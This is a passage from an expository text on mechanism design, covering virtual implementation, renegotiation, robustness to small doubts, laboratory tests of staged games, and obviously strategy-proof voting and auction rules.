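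Plurality fails with three voters who rank a b c, b a c and c a b. All three alternatives tie. If the second voter switches to a b c, only a wins, and c loses even though the first two voters still rank it last and the third still ranks it first. Vartiainen uses profiles of 12 voters to show that every scoring rule, that is, every rule that awards points by rank, fails in a similar way. Kramer's and Simpson's rules, which compare the sizes of majorities, also fail.

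Whether plurality with a runoff passes depends on how ties are treated. Suppose there are four voters and ties go to the earlier letter. Two voters rank c a b and two rank b a c, so b and c reach the second round, and b wins on the tie-break. If the first two switch to a c b, then a and b reach the second round, and a wins on the tie-break. The voters who switched ranked b last, and the other two rank it first, so this version fails even if the game can use lotteries. Vartiainen's version passes because it selects every alternative that ties in the second round, which includes b in both cases. With an odd number of voters, the second round can't end in a tie, so the winner of a two-way second round is last for fewer than half the voters. The argument about majorities then applies again, and the version with the tie-break also passes.

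Vartiainen points out that these results closely match what is known about voting games in which one player moves at a time. Simultaneous moves and integer games may therefore matter less for voting than the general theorems suggest.

### Accepting a small chance of error

A designer can implement far more rules if she accepts a tiny probability of a wrong outcome, which is called *virtual implementation*. Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, study games in which three or more players speak in turn and hear everything said before them. For any social choice function and any ε > 0, they construct such a game whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the prescribed outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. Their result covers Borda's rule with a fixed tie-break, a rule that no staged game can implement exactly.

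Their game has K rounds in which each player announces the whole profile, followed by a last round in which each player announces only her own preferences. It then works as follows:

1. With probability ε, the designer picks a player at random and uses her last announcement to choose a lottery over outcomes. The lotteries are such that each player strictly prefers the one she gets by being honest.
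2. Otherwise, the designer picks one of the K earlier rounds at random. If all players, or all except one, announced the same profile in that round, she applies the social choice function to it. If not, she imposes an arbitrary outcome.
3. The last player to have contradicted the profile from the final round pays a small fine.

Everyone is honest in the last round, round K. A lie there can affect the outcome only if the designer happens to pick that round, and K is large enough that the expected gain from lying is less than the fine. By backward induction, everyone is honest in every round.

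A small ε requires a large K. Suppose there are three players, each values the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and lying about one's own preferences lowers the value of one's personal lottery by 0.3. If ε is 1%, the fine must be below 0.001, so the game needs more than a thousand rounds. The argument also depends on every player expecting the others to reason back through all the rounds.

### Tearing up the contract

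The game for Ann and Ben relies on x, which both like less than the division for C in either state. In state C, Ben agrees with Ann's honest announcement because he expects a challenge to lead to x. But if they reached x, they could agree on something better. Suppose they would settle on 5.5 of each fruit for Ann and 4.5 for Ben. In state C, Ann's payoff would then be 30.25 instead of 27, and Ben's would be 20.25 instead of 7. Since agreeing with Ann gives Ben only 16, he would challenge her even though she was honest. Both agreed divisions satisfy the Pareto condition, but the game can enforce them only through the threat of a division that violates it.

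Maskin and Sjostrom explain that renegotiation is most damaging to implementation when there are two people who value money at a constant rate. If they always renegotiate to an efficient outcome, their payoffs add up to a fixed total, so one person's gain is the other's loss. All the equilibria of such a game give the players the same payoffs, so excluding equilibria that rely on empty threats does not change the payoffs. The general results seem to hold despite renegotiation when there are three or more people and a private good.

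### Small doubts

These games also depend on players knowing each other's preferences, and this assumption has attracted the most damaging criticism. Aghion and colleagues return to the sale and assume that the buyer and seller each receive a private signal of the good's worth. Suppose the good is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14, and the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times and the buyer's once in 10,000. If the seller's signal is 14 and the buyer's is 10, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the good is worth 10.

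Suppose the buyer always reports his signal honestly. If he reports 10, a seller whose signal is 14 concludes that her own signal was wrong and doesn't challenge him. But then a buyer whose signal is 14 can report 10 and save 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues show that even when players can randomise, the equilibria of this game do not approach honest play, however small the doubts become.

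A different pattern of doubts gives the game an equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10 and the seller never challenges. Conflicting signals now usually mean that the good is worth 10, whoever received the low one. If the seller did unexpectedly challenge, the buyer would conclude that she had seen a low signal and that the good was worth only 10, and he would refuse to buy it for 6. The seller expects this refusal, so she accepts a price of 10 even when her own signal is high. The buyer's threat to refuse a good worth 14 was empty when both knew its worth, but a little doubt can make refusing sensible.

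Other staged games have the same problem. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, and later Aghion and colleagues, proved that if a staged game implements a rule that isn't monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts can create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Any such game must have an unwanted Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes, because only monotonic rules can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium relies on an empty threat, which small doubts can make credible.

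This result brings back the impossibility for rules that always select a single winner. If implementation must withstand all small doubts, Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no staged game can implement a non-dictatorial social choice function with three or more possible outcomes on the universal domain. Aghion and colleagues also show that in Moore and Repullo's game with money, honest reporting withstands all such doubts only if the rule is strategy-proof. This impossibility does not apply to monotonic rules that may select several outcomes, such as the weak Pareto rule.

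*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, replies that these doubts are too general. It argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only a narrower class of doubts. This is a reasonable objection to the equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10, because there the seller's low signal outweighs the buyer's high signal about his own valuation. But honest reporting still fails in the first case, where the buyer's signal is already far more accurate than the seller's.

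### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a similar sale with 348 students in Melbourne, in 16 sessions. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was half the value he announced. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could buy the good for 25 if he had announced 20, or for 75 if he had announced 70. If he bought it, the seller received the fine as well as the price. If he refused, the seller also paid 25, and neither got the good.

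Each student played ten rounds with exact information and ten with noisy information, facing a new partner in each round of a treatment. The researchers controlled the noise with coloured balls. When information was exact, the container for a good worth 70 held only red balls. In the noisy versions, 5% or 10% of the balls were the wrong colour. Buyer and seller each saw a separate draw.

| Accuracy of each signal | Buyers who announced 20 after a signal of 70 |
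|---|---|
| Exact | 30.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% |
| 90% | 52.2% |

With exact information, the later stages went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and 4.1% of honest announcements of 70, and buyers who had lied accepted the offer more than 90% of the time. A buyer who lied about a good worth 70 could therefore expect to earn 20, while honesty would usually have earned him 35. Yet many buyers lied, and about one in ten did so in every round.

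Buyers seem to have lied mainly because they feared being challenged even if they were honest, which would have cost them at least 25. In a follow-up with 90 students, the researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. Buyers expected sellers to challenge 30.4% of honest announcements of 70 and 58.7% of lies, but the true rates were 9.1% and 85.0%. By the buyers' average estimates, honesty would earn about 17 and lying about 37. At the true rates, honesty earned about 30 and lying 26. Most of the buyers who told the truth believed that a lie would pay better, so much of the honesty came from a preference for being honest rather than from the incentives.

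Anger can also disrupt these games, because the mechanism requires a buyer caught in a lie to accept the seller's offer, and he may refuse it to punish her. Aghion and colleagues made this expensive by choosing stakes at which a buyer had to give up 60 cents to cost the seller a dollar. Earlier work by Fehr, Powell and Wilkening had found that reciprocity can make such mechanisms fail. Estimates from their data suggest that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's earnings, even after a justified challenge.

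Longer games may be harder still. Aghion and colleagues describe an experiment by Sefton and Yavas on staged versions of a virtual implementation game. Versions with 8 and 12 stages, which in theory gave players the right incentives, performed worse than a 4-stage version that lacked those incentives.

One repair is to remove the challenge that buyers fear. When Aghion and colleagues prevented sellers from challenging an announcement of 70, buyers with exact information lied far less. This works in a sale where only the buyer has something to reveal, but not when both sides must report honestly. Even with this change, buyers still lied often when signals were noisy. In a separate treatment of the original game, signals that were wrong only 1% of the time raised lying to about the level seen with 5% noise.

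## Obvious strategy-proofness: a condition on the game itself

The buyers in the Melbourne experiment lied mainly because they misjudged the sellers. Under a strategy-proof rule, participants don't need to predict what others will do, but people still misreport. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) cite evidence of this from laboratories and real matching systems in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*. Telling participants that the rule is strategy-proof reduces misreporting but does not eliminate it.

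A dominant plan helps only a player who recognises it. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, warns that people who cannot see that honesty is safe may refuse to take part or may behave in ways that undermine the procedure. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter condition than strategy-proofness, which applies to the game people play rather than to the resulting social choice function.

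### A bidder with a value of 4

Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, illustrate the condition with a bidder who values an item at 4. Suppose she is choosing between an honest bid of 4 and a bid of 6 in a sealed second-price auction.

| Highest rival bid | Her gain if she bids 4 | Her gain if she bids 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
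| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the honest bid does at least as well, so it is dominant. But to see this, she has to compare the two bids row by row. If she looks only at the possible outcomes of each bid, she sees that the honest bid might gain her nothing and the bid of 6 might gain her 4.

Now suppose that the price rises on a clock until only one bidder is left, who buys the item at that price. When the clock is at 3, leaving gives her 0. If she stays in and plans to leave at 4, she either gets nothing or buys the item for at most 4, so the worst result of staying is as good as the best result of leaving. Once the clock reaches 4, leaving gives her 0 and staying can never give her more. She can work this out without considering what her rivals might bid.

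If everyone is honest, both auctions give the item to the person who values it most, at a price equal to the second-highest value. They therefore implement the same social choice function, and because strategy-proofness is a property of that function, it cannot be used to distinguish between them.

### The definition

Two plans, s and t, *diverge* at a point in the game if the player could reach that point under either plan and the plans choose different moves there. Plan s is *obviously dominant* for player i if, wherever it diverges from another plan, the worst outcome that can follow from s is at least as good for her as the best outcome that can follow from the other plan. In symbols, take any other plan t, any point h where s and t diverge, and any two lists r and r′ of the other players' plans that allow the game to reach h. Then

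g(s, r) must be at least as good for player i as g(t, r′).

Ordinary dominance requires this only when r and r′ are the same list, which means comparing two entries in one row of the bidder's table. Obvious dominance also compares entries in different rows. It treats chance moves like the moves of another player, so it compares the unluckiest draw after s with the luckiest draw after t.

A staged game is *obviously strategy-proof*, or OSP, if every player has an obviously dominant plan for every preference she might hold. These plans are also dominant, so by the revelation argument an OSP game always produces a strategy-proof rule. So on the universal domain of strict rankings, every OSP game with three or more possible outcomes produces a dictatorial rule. Every dictatorial rule also comes from an OSP game, in which the dictator names the outcome. The stricter condition makes a difference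 on the restricted domains, where non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules exist.

Li also proves that no group can depart from honesty in an OSP game in a way that makes all its members better off. When the first member departs, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good for her as anything that could follow her departure, whatever her partners do, so she cannot gain.

This result implies that no OSP game exists for the public-project payments described earlier, because two people could exploit them by lying together. The converse is false. No group can exploit top trading cycles, a rule for exchanging houses, in this way, but Li shows that no OSP game implements it when there are three or more owners.

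### What a player has to understand

Li interprets the definition precisely in terms of limited reasoning. Suppose player 1 ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d and chooses between left and right without seeing player 2's move.

| Player 2's move | Game A: left | Game A: right | Game B: left | Game B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | a | b | a | d |
| Down | c | d | c | b |

Left is dominant for player 1 in game A but not in game B, where right produces b and left produces c if player 2 moves down. In both games, left can lead to a or c and right can lead to b or d, so someone who knows only which outcomes can follow each of her own moves cannot tell the games apart.

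Two games are *indistinguishable* to a player if her points and moves in one correspond to those in the other, with the same possible sequences and the same possible outcomes after each sequence. Li's first theorem is that a plan is obviously dominant in a game exactly when the corresponding plan is dominant in every game that the player cannot distinguish from the original.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test because a bidder cannot distinguish it from a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In both, she writes down a number and then either gets the item for no more than that number or pays nothing. But if the item is worth 4 to her and her rivals in a third-price auction bid 5 and 1, an honest bid loses, while a bid of 6 wins the item for 1.

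The proof has two directions.

1. Suppose s is not obviously dominant. Then at some point h, the worst outcome x after s is worse for the player than the best outcome y after some other plan t. Li constructs a new game in which the others follow a script. They make the moves that lead to h, and then the moves that lead to x if she follows s, or to y if she follows t. A chance move at the start nearly always selects this script and otherwise selects the original game, without telling her which. Everything that was possible before is still possible, so she cannot distinguish the new game from the original. But t now does better than s on average, so s is not dominant in the new game.
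2. Suppose s is not dominant in some indistinguishable game. Then against some moves by the others, another plan t does better. The outcomes of s and t in that case are also possible in the original game after the point where the plans diverge. There, the worst outcome after s is worse than the best outcome after t, so s is not obviously dominant.

### Promises to one player at a time

A second theorem gives the same condition without assuming any limits on the players' reasoning. Suppose the designer talks to each player privately, and each player sees only her own conversation and the final outcome. The designer can commit to a promise only if the player who received it could detect her breaking it.

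In a sealed-bid second-price auction, an auctioneer who receives bids of 10 and 6 can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was 9 and charge her that amount. The winner cannot distinguish this from an honest outcome, so a bidder who suspects the trick has a reason to bid less than her value. In a rising-price auction, the auctioneer can promise each bidder that she may leave at any price and pay nothing, and that if she wins she will pay the price on the clock. He could still invent rivals to push the price up, but as long as he keeps these promises, a bidder can do no better than to stay until the price reaches her value.

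Li proves that promises of this kind can support a rule if and only if some OSP game implements it. A promise that a player can check amounts to a promise to run one of the games that she cannot distinguish from the announced one. Honesty is safe for her only if it is dominant in all of them, and by the first theorem this means it is obviously dominant. The result is useful for online auctions, where bidders may not be able to check that their rivals exist.

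### Games of public announcements

Under ordinary dominance, a designer can replace any staged game with a single sealed report. This doesn't work for OSP games, since it would turn the rising-price auction into a sealed second-price auction, which is not OSP. Bade and Gonczarowski prove a weaker principle for OSP games. If some OSP game implements a social choice function, then so does an OSP *gradual revelation* game, in which players take turns publicly announcing smaller sets that contain their preferences, and the announcements determine the outcome. In this game, nobody moves twice in a row, every move is a real choice, and a player who can already secure her outcome does so at once and reveals her preferences in full.

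Mackenzie (2018), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, calls games of this general type *round table* games and proves that they are sufficient even if the original game makes players forget their earlier moves. If the rule involves chance, the designer can make all the draws at the start by choosing a round table game at random.

The conversion has three main parts:

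- Let everyone see every move. A player who knows more has fewer possibilities to consider, so the worst result of honesty can only improve and the best result of departing can only get worse. It doesn't matter that the others know more too, because obvious dominance already allows for every move they could make.
- Delete every part of the game that honest players never reach. This again only removes possibilities.
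- Replace each remaining move with a public statement that the player has one of the preferences for which the honest plan chooses that move.

Publicity had the opposite effect in the median game described earlier, where honesty stopped being dominant once the later voters could hear voter 1's number. Mackenzie proves that a social choice function has an OSP game if and only if some round table game implements it in ordinary dominant plans. Everyone hears everything in a round table game, so the others can plan to punish an honest announcement and reward a false one. A plan that is dominant against all such responses must have a worst outcome at least as good as the best outcome of departing from it, which is the definition of obvious dominance.

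One can prove that no OSP game exists for a rule by considering only these games. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority. If an OSP game implemented this rule, some round table game would too, and one voter would have to announce first. Suppose she prefers a. The other two might both choose b if she announces a, and might both choose a if she announces b. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant for the first voter, whoever she is, so no sequence of moves can make the rule OSP.

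### Searching for a game

Unlike the ordinary revelation principle, these results don't give the designer a single game to check. The players may speak in many orders and divide their preferences in many ways, and the number of possible games grows exponentially with the number of preferences each player might have. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2022) shows that a designer can still find an OSP game, or establish that there is none, without trying them all.

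Their method uses yes-or-no questions about one player's preferences. A question is *obvious* if, given the earlier answers, every possible outcome of an honest answer is at least as good for the player as every possible outcome of a lie. The algorithm starts with all preference profiles and selects any obvious question whose answer is not already known. Each answer leaves a smaller set of profiles, on which the algorithm repeats the process.

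The algorithm never has to go back and try a different question. Narrowing the set of profiles never adds possible outcomes, so an obvious question remains obvious. If the algorithm always gets down to a single profile, the questions it has asked form an OSP game. If it reaches a larger set with no obvious question left, no OSP game exists. For the majority vote among three people, there is no obvious question even at the start.

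Deciding whether a rule has an OSP game is about as hard computationally as checking whether the rule is strategy-proof. If the designer has a table listing every player's payoff at every profile, checking strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the table's size, and deciding whether an OSP game exists takes time that grows more slowly than the square of that size. These tables become enormous when there are many voters, so Golowich and Li also consider rules described by a network of logic gates. Both problems are then co-NP-complete, so a "no" answer always has a short proof, but computer scientists believe that no fast method works in every case.

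### Auctions and priority games in the laboratory

Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people were much more likely to play the dominant strategy in a rising-price auction than with sealed bids, but they compared only two groups of each kind. Li ran a larger test in 2015 with 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of games, each consisting of a sealed game that was only strategy-proof and an OSP game that implemented the same rule:

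- An auction for a money prize, either with sealed second-price bids or with a rising price. Each bidder knew only what the prize was worth to herself.
- The same auctions with a random surcharge of up to $3, which the players learned only afterwards. This made both versions unfamiliar.
- A priority game for four money prizes worth up to $1.25. In the sealed version, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes, and a computer gave each player in order of priority the best remaining prize on her list. In the OSP version, the players took turns picking a prize.

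A player in the sealed priority game might get the third-best prize if she ranks the prizes honestly, and might get the second-best if she lists that one first. Lying cannot help her, but she has to reason case by case to see this. In the OSP version, she takes the most valuable prize left.

The next table shows the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The gap would be zero if everyone bid their true value.

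| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

With honest bidding, the winner of a standard auction could expect to gain about $4, so the errors in the sealed version were larger than the expected gain. In the priority games, 36% of the sealed games and 7% of the OSP games ended in an outcome that honest play would not have produced. The most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first.

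Ten rounds for small prizes may not be good evidence about decisions people make once. Li therefore ran the priority games again in 2017 with 404 students, who played a single round for prizes twelve times as large. The results were almost the same, with 40% of the sealed games and 8% of the OSP games not ending in the dominant-strategy outcome. Students who submitted a dishonest list lost $2.30 on average.

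Mistaken beliefs about other players cannot explain these differences, because a dominant plan is best whatever a player believes the others will do. The mistakes must come from misunderstanding the game or from some difference in how the two versions feel to play. A rising price differs from a sealed bid in several ways, so Li's auctions do not show which of them matters.

### Which feature of the clock matters

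Gonczarowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch as evidence that presenting a sealed auction as a clock auction can help people see that honesty is best. The experimenters repeated Li's standard and surcharge auctions in Berlin, with 66 to 72 participants in each of five versions:

| Version | When people bid | Is the number of remaining bidders visible? | OSP? |
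|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | In advance | No clock | No |
| Sealed bids, replayed on a clock | In advance | No | No |
| Sealed bids, replayed on a clock | In advance | Yes | No |
| Rising price | Live | No | Yes |
| Rising price | Live | Yes | Yes |

In the replayed versions, people submitted sealed bids and then watched the price rise, dropping out automatically when it reached their bids. They could not act after bidding, so the strategic situation was the same as in the ordinary sealed auction.

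After the first three rounds, showing the clock alone accounted for about half of the total reduction in errors between the sealed auction and the standard rising-price auction. Letting people bid live, the step that makes the auction OSP, accounted for 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40%, although a bidder learns nothing from this number about what the item is worth to her. In the ordinary sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, while the share stayed below 20% in every version with a clock.

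These results weaken the case for OSP as an explanation of why the clock works, since most of the clock's benefit came from features that the definition ignores. But the clock replays helped only people who bid repeatedly and could learn from what they saw. In the first round, the two OSP versions produced much smaller errors than the three sealed ones. The experimenters suggest that people may have been more familiar with rising prices. They found no such advantage in the unfamiliar surcharge auctions, but by then the participants had already played ten auctions. People applying to schools or hospitals often have only one chance, so Li's single-round priority game is closer to their situation, and the difference there was large.

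Asking for choices in stages can also help in games that aren't OSP. In *deferred acceptance*, which many cities and professions use for matching, every applicant first applies to her favourite institution. Each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This repeats until there are no more rejections. In an experiment by Bó and Hakimov, people played optimally more often when they made these choices one at a time than when they submitted whole lists. OSP cannot explain this improvement, because Gonczarowski and colleagues report that deferred acceptance has no OSP game except under rare patterns of priorities.

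### What the definition leaves out

Li acknowledges that OSP captures only one kind of simplicity. Any multiple-choice mathematics quiz is OSP, however hard the questions, because the right answers don't depend on what anyone else does. The definition also leaves out the effort of finding a good plan in a long game. It requires only that a player who already has the right plan can see at each move that departing from it would not help.

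In the rising-price auction, staying in at 3 is safe only because the bidder expects to leave at 4. In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) therefore propose standards that depend on how far ahead players can plan. By these standards, a posted price, which a buyer can take or leave, is simpler than a rising-price auction, although both are OSP.

OSP does not depend on how a game is worded, so it also does not reflect improvements that come from explaining the game better. Gonczarowski and colleagues propose keeping the sealed report and using menus, like those in the two-voter proof, to describe the rule to each player. The description first explains how the other players' reports determine her menu, then states that she will get whatever she ranks highest on it. The proof that honesty is best then takes one sentence: her report cannot change the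 menu, and an honest report gets her favourite item from it.

Every strategy-proof rule has a menu description. For the three-voter median, a voter learns that she can obtain either of the other two votes or anything between them, and that the rule will choose whichever of these options is closest to her own vote. In an experiment on this rule, 80% of votes were honest when voters read the menu description and 70% when they read the usual one, with 100 people in each group. For the second-price auction, the menu description made no difference.

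The description in effect puts each player last, choosing from a menu the others have already fixed. If she could see the menu, picking her favourite would be obviously dominant. But she still submits her report without seeing it, so by Li's definition the game has not changed.

A player's menu in deferred acceptance was hard to find. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that she can find it by imagining the procedure run without her, with the institutions making offers to the applicants. Her menu consists of the institutions that rank her above the applicant they end up with. This description makes it easy to see why honesty is safe, but harder to see why two applicants never end up with the same place.

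In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested five descriptions on 542 people, some of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online. Each person competed with three computer players for four prizes over ten rounds, then answered 18 questions about whether misreporting could ever help.

| What participants learned | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
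|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rule | 54% | 48% |
| The usual procedure, in full | 56% | 56% |
| The menu procedure, in full | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| The two menu steps, without the procedure | 71% | 59% |

Learning how the rule works did little to teach people that honesty was best. Of those who learned the usual procedure, 76% could work out an outcome without a mistake on their first attempt, but they scored about the same on the questions as people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description was the most effective, but it changed behaviour only slightly. Most people who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the questions ranked the prizes honestly in 80 to 100% of rounds, while everyone else did so only about half the time. Better descriptions can therefore work for people who fully understand them, but in this experiment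 about two in five rankings were dishonest even with the best description.

A designer may still have good reasons to use a game that she cannot make simple, either by changing its moves or by explaining it better. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, study designers who face players with limited strategic skill. With a game that is not simple, such a designer can no longer predict how people will play, but she may do better than with any simple game, however the players resolve their confusion.

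## Which voting rules are obviously strategy-proof

When voters may rank three or more outcomes in any order, dictatorships are the only onto rules that are strategy-proof, and they are also obviously strategy-proof (OSP). When there are only two outcomes, or when voters' preferences are restricted, some rules without a dictator are strategy-proof, but fewer of them are OSP. Below, a rule counts as OSP if some OSP game implements it.

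### Two outcomes

With two outcomes, a and b, a strategy-proof rule amounts to a list of the groups that can get a by voting for it. If a group is on the list, so is every larger group that contains it. For majority voting among five people, the list contains every group of three or more.

The earlier argument that no order of moves makes a three-person majority vote OSP also applies to other quotas. Suppose a wins if at least q of n voters choose it, where 1 < q < n. One vote alone cannot settle the result, so the first voter may lose if she votes honestly and get her preferred result if she lies, depending on how the others vote.

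The two extreme quotas avoid this problem. Suppose a jury convicts only if all its members agree, and the jurors vote in turn. A juror who favours acquittal can secure it by voting to acquit. If a juror who favours conviction votes to convict, the worst possible outcome is an acquittal, which is also what she would get by voting to acquit. Honest voting is therefore obviously dominant for every juror.

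Bade and Gonczarowski prove that every onto OSP rule for two outcomes can be run as a game they call a *proto-dictatorship*. Voters move one at a time, at most once each. Each voter before the last can impose one particular outcome or pass, and the last voter chooses between the two outcomes. In one such game, voter 1 can impose a, then voter 2 can impose b, and then voter 3 decides. So a wins if voter 1 wants it, or if voters 2 and 3 both do.

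No other games work, because a voter has only two possible preferences and her first real choice reveals which one she has. If both outcomes were still possible after either answer, she might get the worse outcome by answering honestly and the better one by lying. At least one answer must therefore settle the result. If the other answer doesn't settle it, the remaining voters decide, and the same reasoning applies to whoever moves next.

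This gives a simple test for the opening move. The first voter must either be able to get a by herself or be able to impose b because she belongs to every group that can get a. *On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2019) gives an example with five voters in which the smallest groups that can get a are voters 1 and 2, voters 1 and 3, and voters 4 and 5. No voter can get a alone, and none belongs to all three groups, so the rule is not OSP, although it is strategy-proof. When a rule has a suitable first voter, the designer can remove her and repeat the test on the remaining voters.

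The next table counts the onto rules for two outcomes when nobody is indifferent.

| Voters | Strategy-proof rules | OSP rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 166 | 94 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 667 |

With three voters, majority voting is the only one of the 18 strategy-proof rules that is not obviously strategy-proof (OSP). It is also the only one that treats both the voters and the outcomes alike. Among rules that treat voters alike, only those with a quota of one vote or of all votes are OSP, however many voters there are.

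Arribillaga and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that majority voting between two candidates is not obviously strategy-proof (OSP), since honesty seems plainly best there. To see this, a voter only has to notice that a vote for a can never help b. But she has to hold the other votes fixed while she compares her own two options, and OSP is designed for people who do not reason in this way.

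### Why the median fails

When preferences are single-peaked, the strategy-proof rules include the median and Moulin's other rules with fixed votes. The median of three or more voters' favourites is not OSP, for much the same reason that majority voting is not.

Suppose some OSP game implements the median. By the earlier results on public announcements, we can assume that voters publicly announce their preferences bit by bit and that every move is a real choice. Let y be the favourite of the first voter to speak.

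1. She makes the honest announcement. All the other voters may turn out to have the same favourite, y′, which differs from hers. They are a majority, so the median is y′.
2. She makes a different announcement. All the other voters may turn out to have y as their favourite, and then the median is y.

The worst result she can get from honesty is no better for her than y′, and the best she can get from lying is y, which she prefers to y′. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, so no such game exists. The same proof rules out every position except the lowest and highest favourites, because the voters other than the first can always determine the result by agreeing.

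### Stop or continue

Unlike the median rule, the rule that picks the lowest favourite has an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) game, provided that the scale has a lowest point. Suppose three housemates who want 17, 20 and 24 degrees must choose a whole number from 15 to 25. Starting at 15, someone reads out each temperature in turn and asks every housemate whether to stop there. Nobody stops at 15 or 16, but the housemate who wants 17 stops at 17, so that is the result.

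The housemate who wants 20 would get 16 by stopping at 16. If she continues and plans to stop at 20, the result will be from 16 to 20, which is never worse for her than 16. At 20, stopping gives her exactly what she wants. The game resembles the rising-price auction. Counting down from 25 implements the highest favourite in the same way.

### Dictatorship with safeguards against extremism

Bade and Gonczarowski show that the other OSP rules for single-peaked preferences combine these two games with dictatorship. They call such a rule a *dictatorship with safeguards against extremism*. One voter, the dictator, may choose freely within a central range. To go beyond it, she needs the consent of certain other voters, and more voters may have to consent to policies further out.

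Suppose policies are whole numbers, and voter 2 may block any policy below 3 or above 6. The dictator can always choose anything from 3 to 6. If voter 2's favourite is 8, he has no reason to block 7 or 8, but he will block everything below 3 and above 8, so the dictator can choose anything from 3 to 8. She gets 8 if her favourite is 10, 3 if it is 1, and 7 if it is 7.

The dictator moves first. She either names a policy from 3 to 6, which ends the game, or says "higher" or "lower". If she says "higher", voter 2 may stop at 6. If voter 2 doesn't stop, the policy rises one step at a time, and either of them may stop it at each step. The table shows the game when the dictator's favourite is 10 and voter 2's is 8.

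| Policy | Who moves | Honest choice | Worst result of honesty | Best result of anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Dictator | Say "higher" | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | Voter 2 | Continue | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | Dictator | Continue | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | Voter 2 | Continue | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | Dictator | Continue | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Voter 2 | Stop | 8 | 9 |

In every row, the player whose turn it is likes the worst result of being honest at least as much as the best result of any other choice. In the last row, 8 is voter 2's favourite, and continuing could give him nothing closer than 9.

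If the dictator's favourite is 1, she says "lower", and voter 2 can then stop at 3. He does, because any further move would take the policy farther from 8. Saying "lower" could not leave the dictator worse off, because the worst possible result was 3, which was also the best she could have got by naming a policy or saying "higher".

If a third voter could block only policies above 9, then 7 would still need only voter 2's consent, while 10 would need the consent of both voter 2 and voter 3. The extreme cases are an ordinary dictatorship, where nobody can block anything, and a rule that selects the lowest of the voters' favourite policies, where everyone can block any rise above the lowest point of the scale.

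With two voters, every onto, strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is a dictatorship with safeguards, so requiring OSP excludes none of them. An example is the rule mentioned earlier, under which housemate 1 gets his favourite temperature if it is at least 18, and otherwise housemate 2 can raise the temperature as far as 18. With three voters, requiring OSP starts to exclude some strategy-proof rules.

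Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is especially restrictive for rules that treat all voters alike. Moulin's rules of this kind take the median of the n favourites and n − 1 fixed votes. Arribillaga and colleagues' results imply that such a rule is OSP only if all the fixed votes are at the same point. The rule then selects that point if there are favourites on both sides of it, and otherwise the favourite closest to it. For three housemates and the 11 temperatures from 15 to 25, there are 66 ways to place the two fixed votes, and only 11 give an OSP rule. The earlier example, with fixed votes at 18 and 19, is not OSP, but it would be if both were at 18. Favourites of 17, 20 and 24 would then lead to 18.

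Bade and Gonczarowski need to assume only one efficiency condition, unanimity, and the Pareto condition follows. If the dictator names a policy in the central range, it is her favourite, so any change would hurt her. If she says "higher" and another voter stops the game before it reaches her favourite, moving the policy up would hurt that voter and moving it down would hurt the dictator.

### Neighbouring policies

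When policies are separate points, such as whole numbers, a few more rules are OSP. Suppose the dictator may choose freely up to 4, and voter 2 can stop the policy at 5 but not at 4. The game can also let voter 2 call for *arbitration*, in which voter 3 chooses between 4 and 5. If the dictator says "higher" and voter 2's favourite is 2, voter 2 calls for arbitration. This is safe because the worst result is 5, and neither stopping nor continuing could give him a lower policy than that. Voters 2 and 3 can then hold the policy at 4 together, although neither can do so alone.

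More generally, the arbitration can be any proto-dictatorship, since it is a vote between two outcomes. The arbitration works only because nobody's favourite can lie between 4 and 5. Bade and Gonczarowski note that it disappears if the same rule must work on finer and finer scales.

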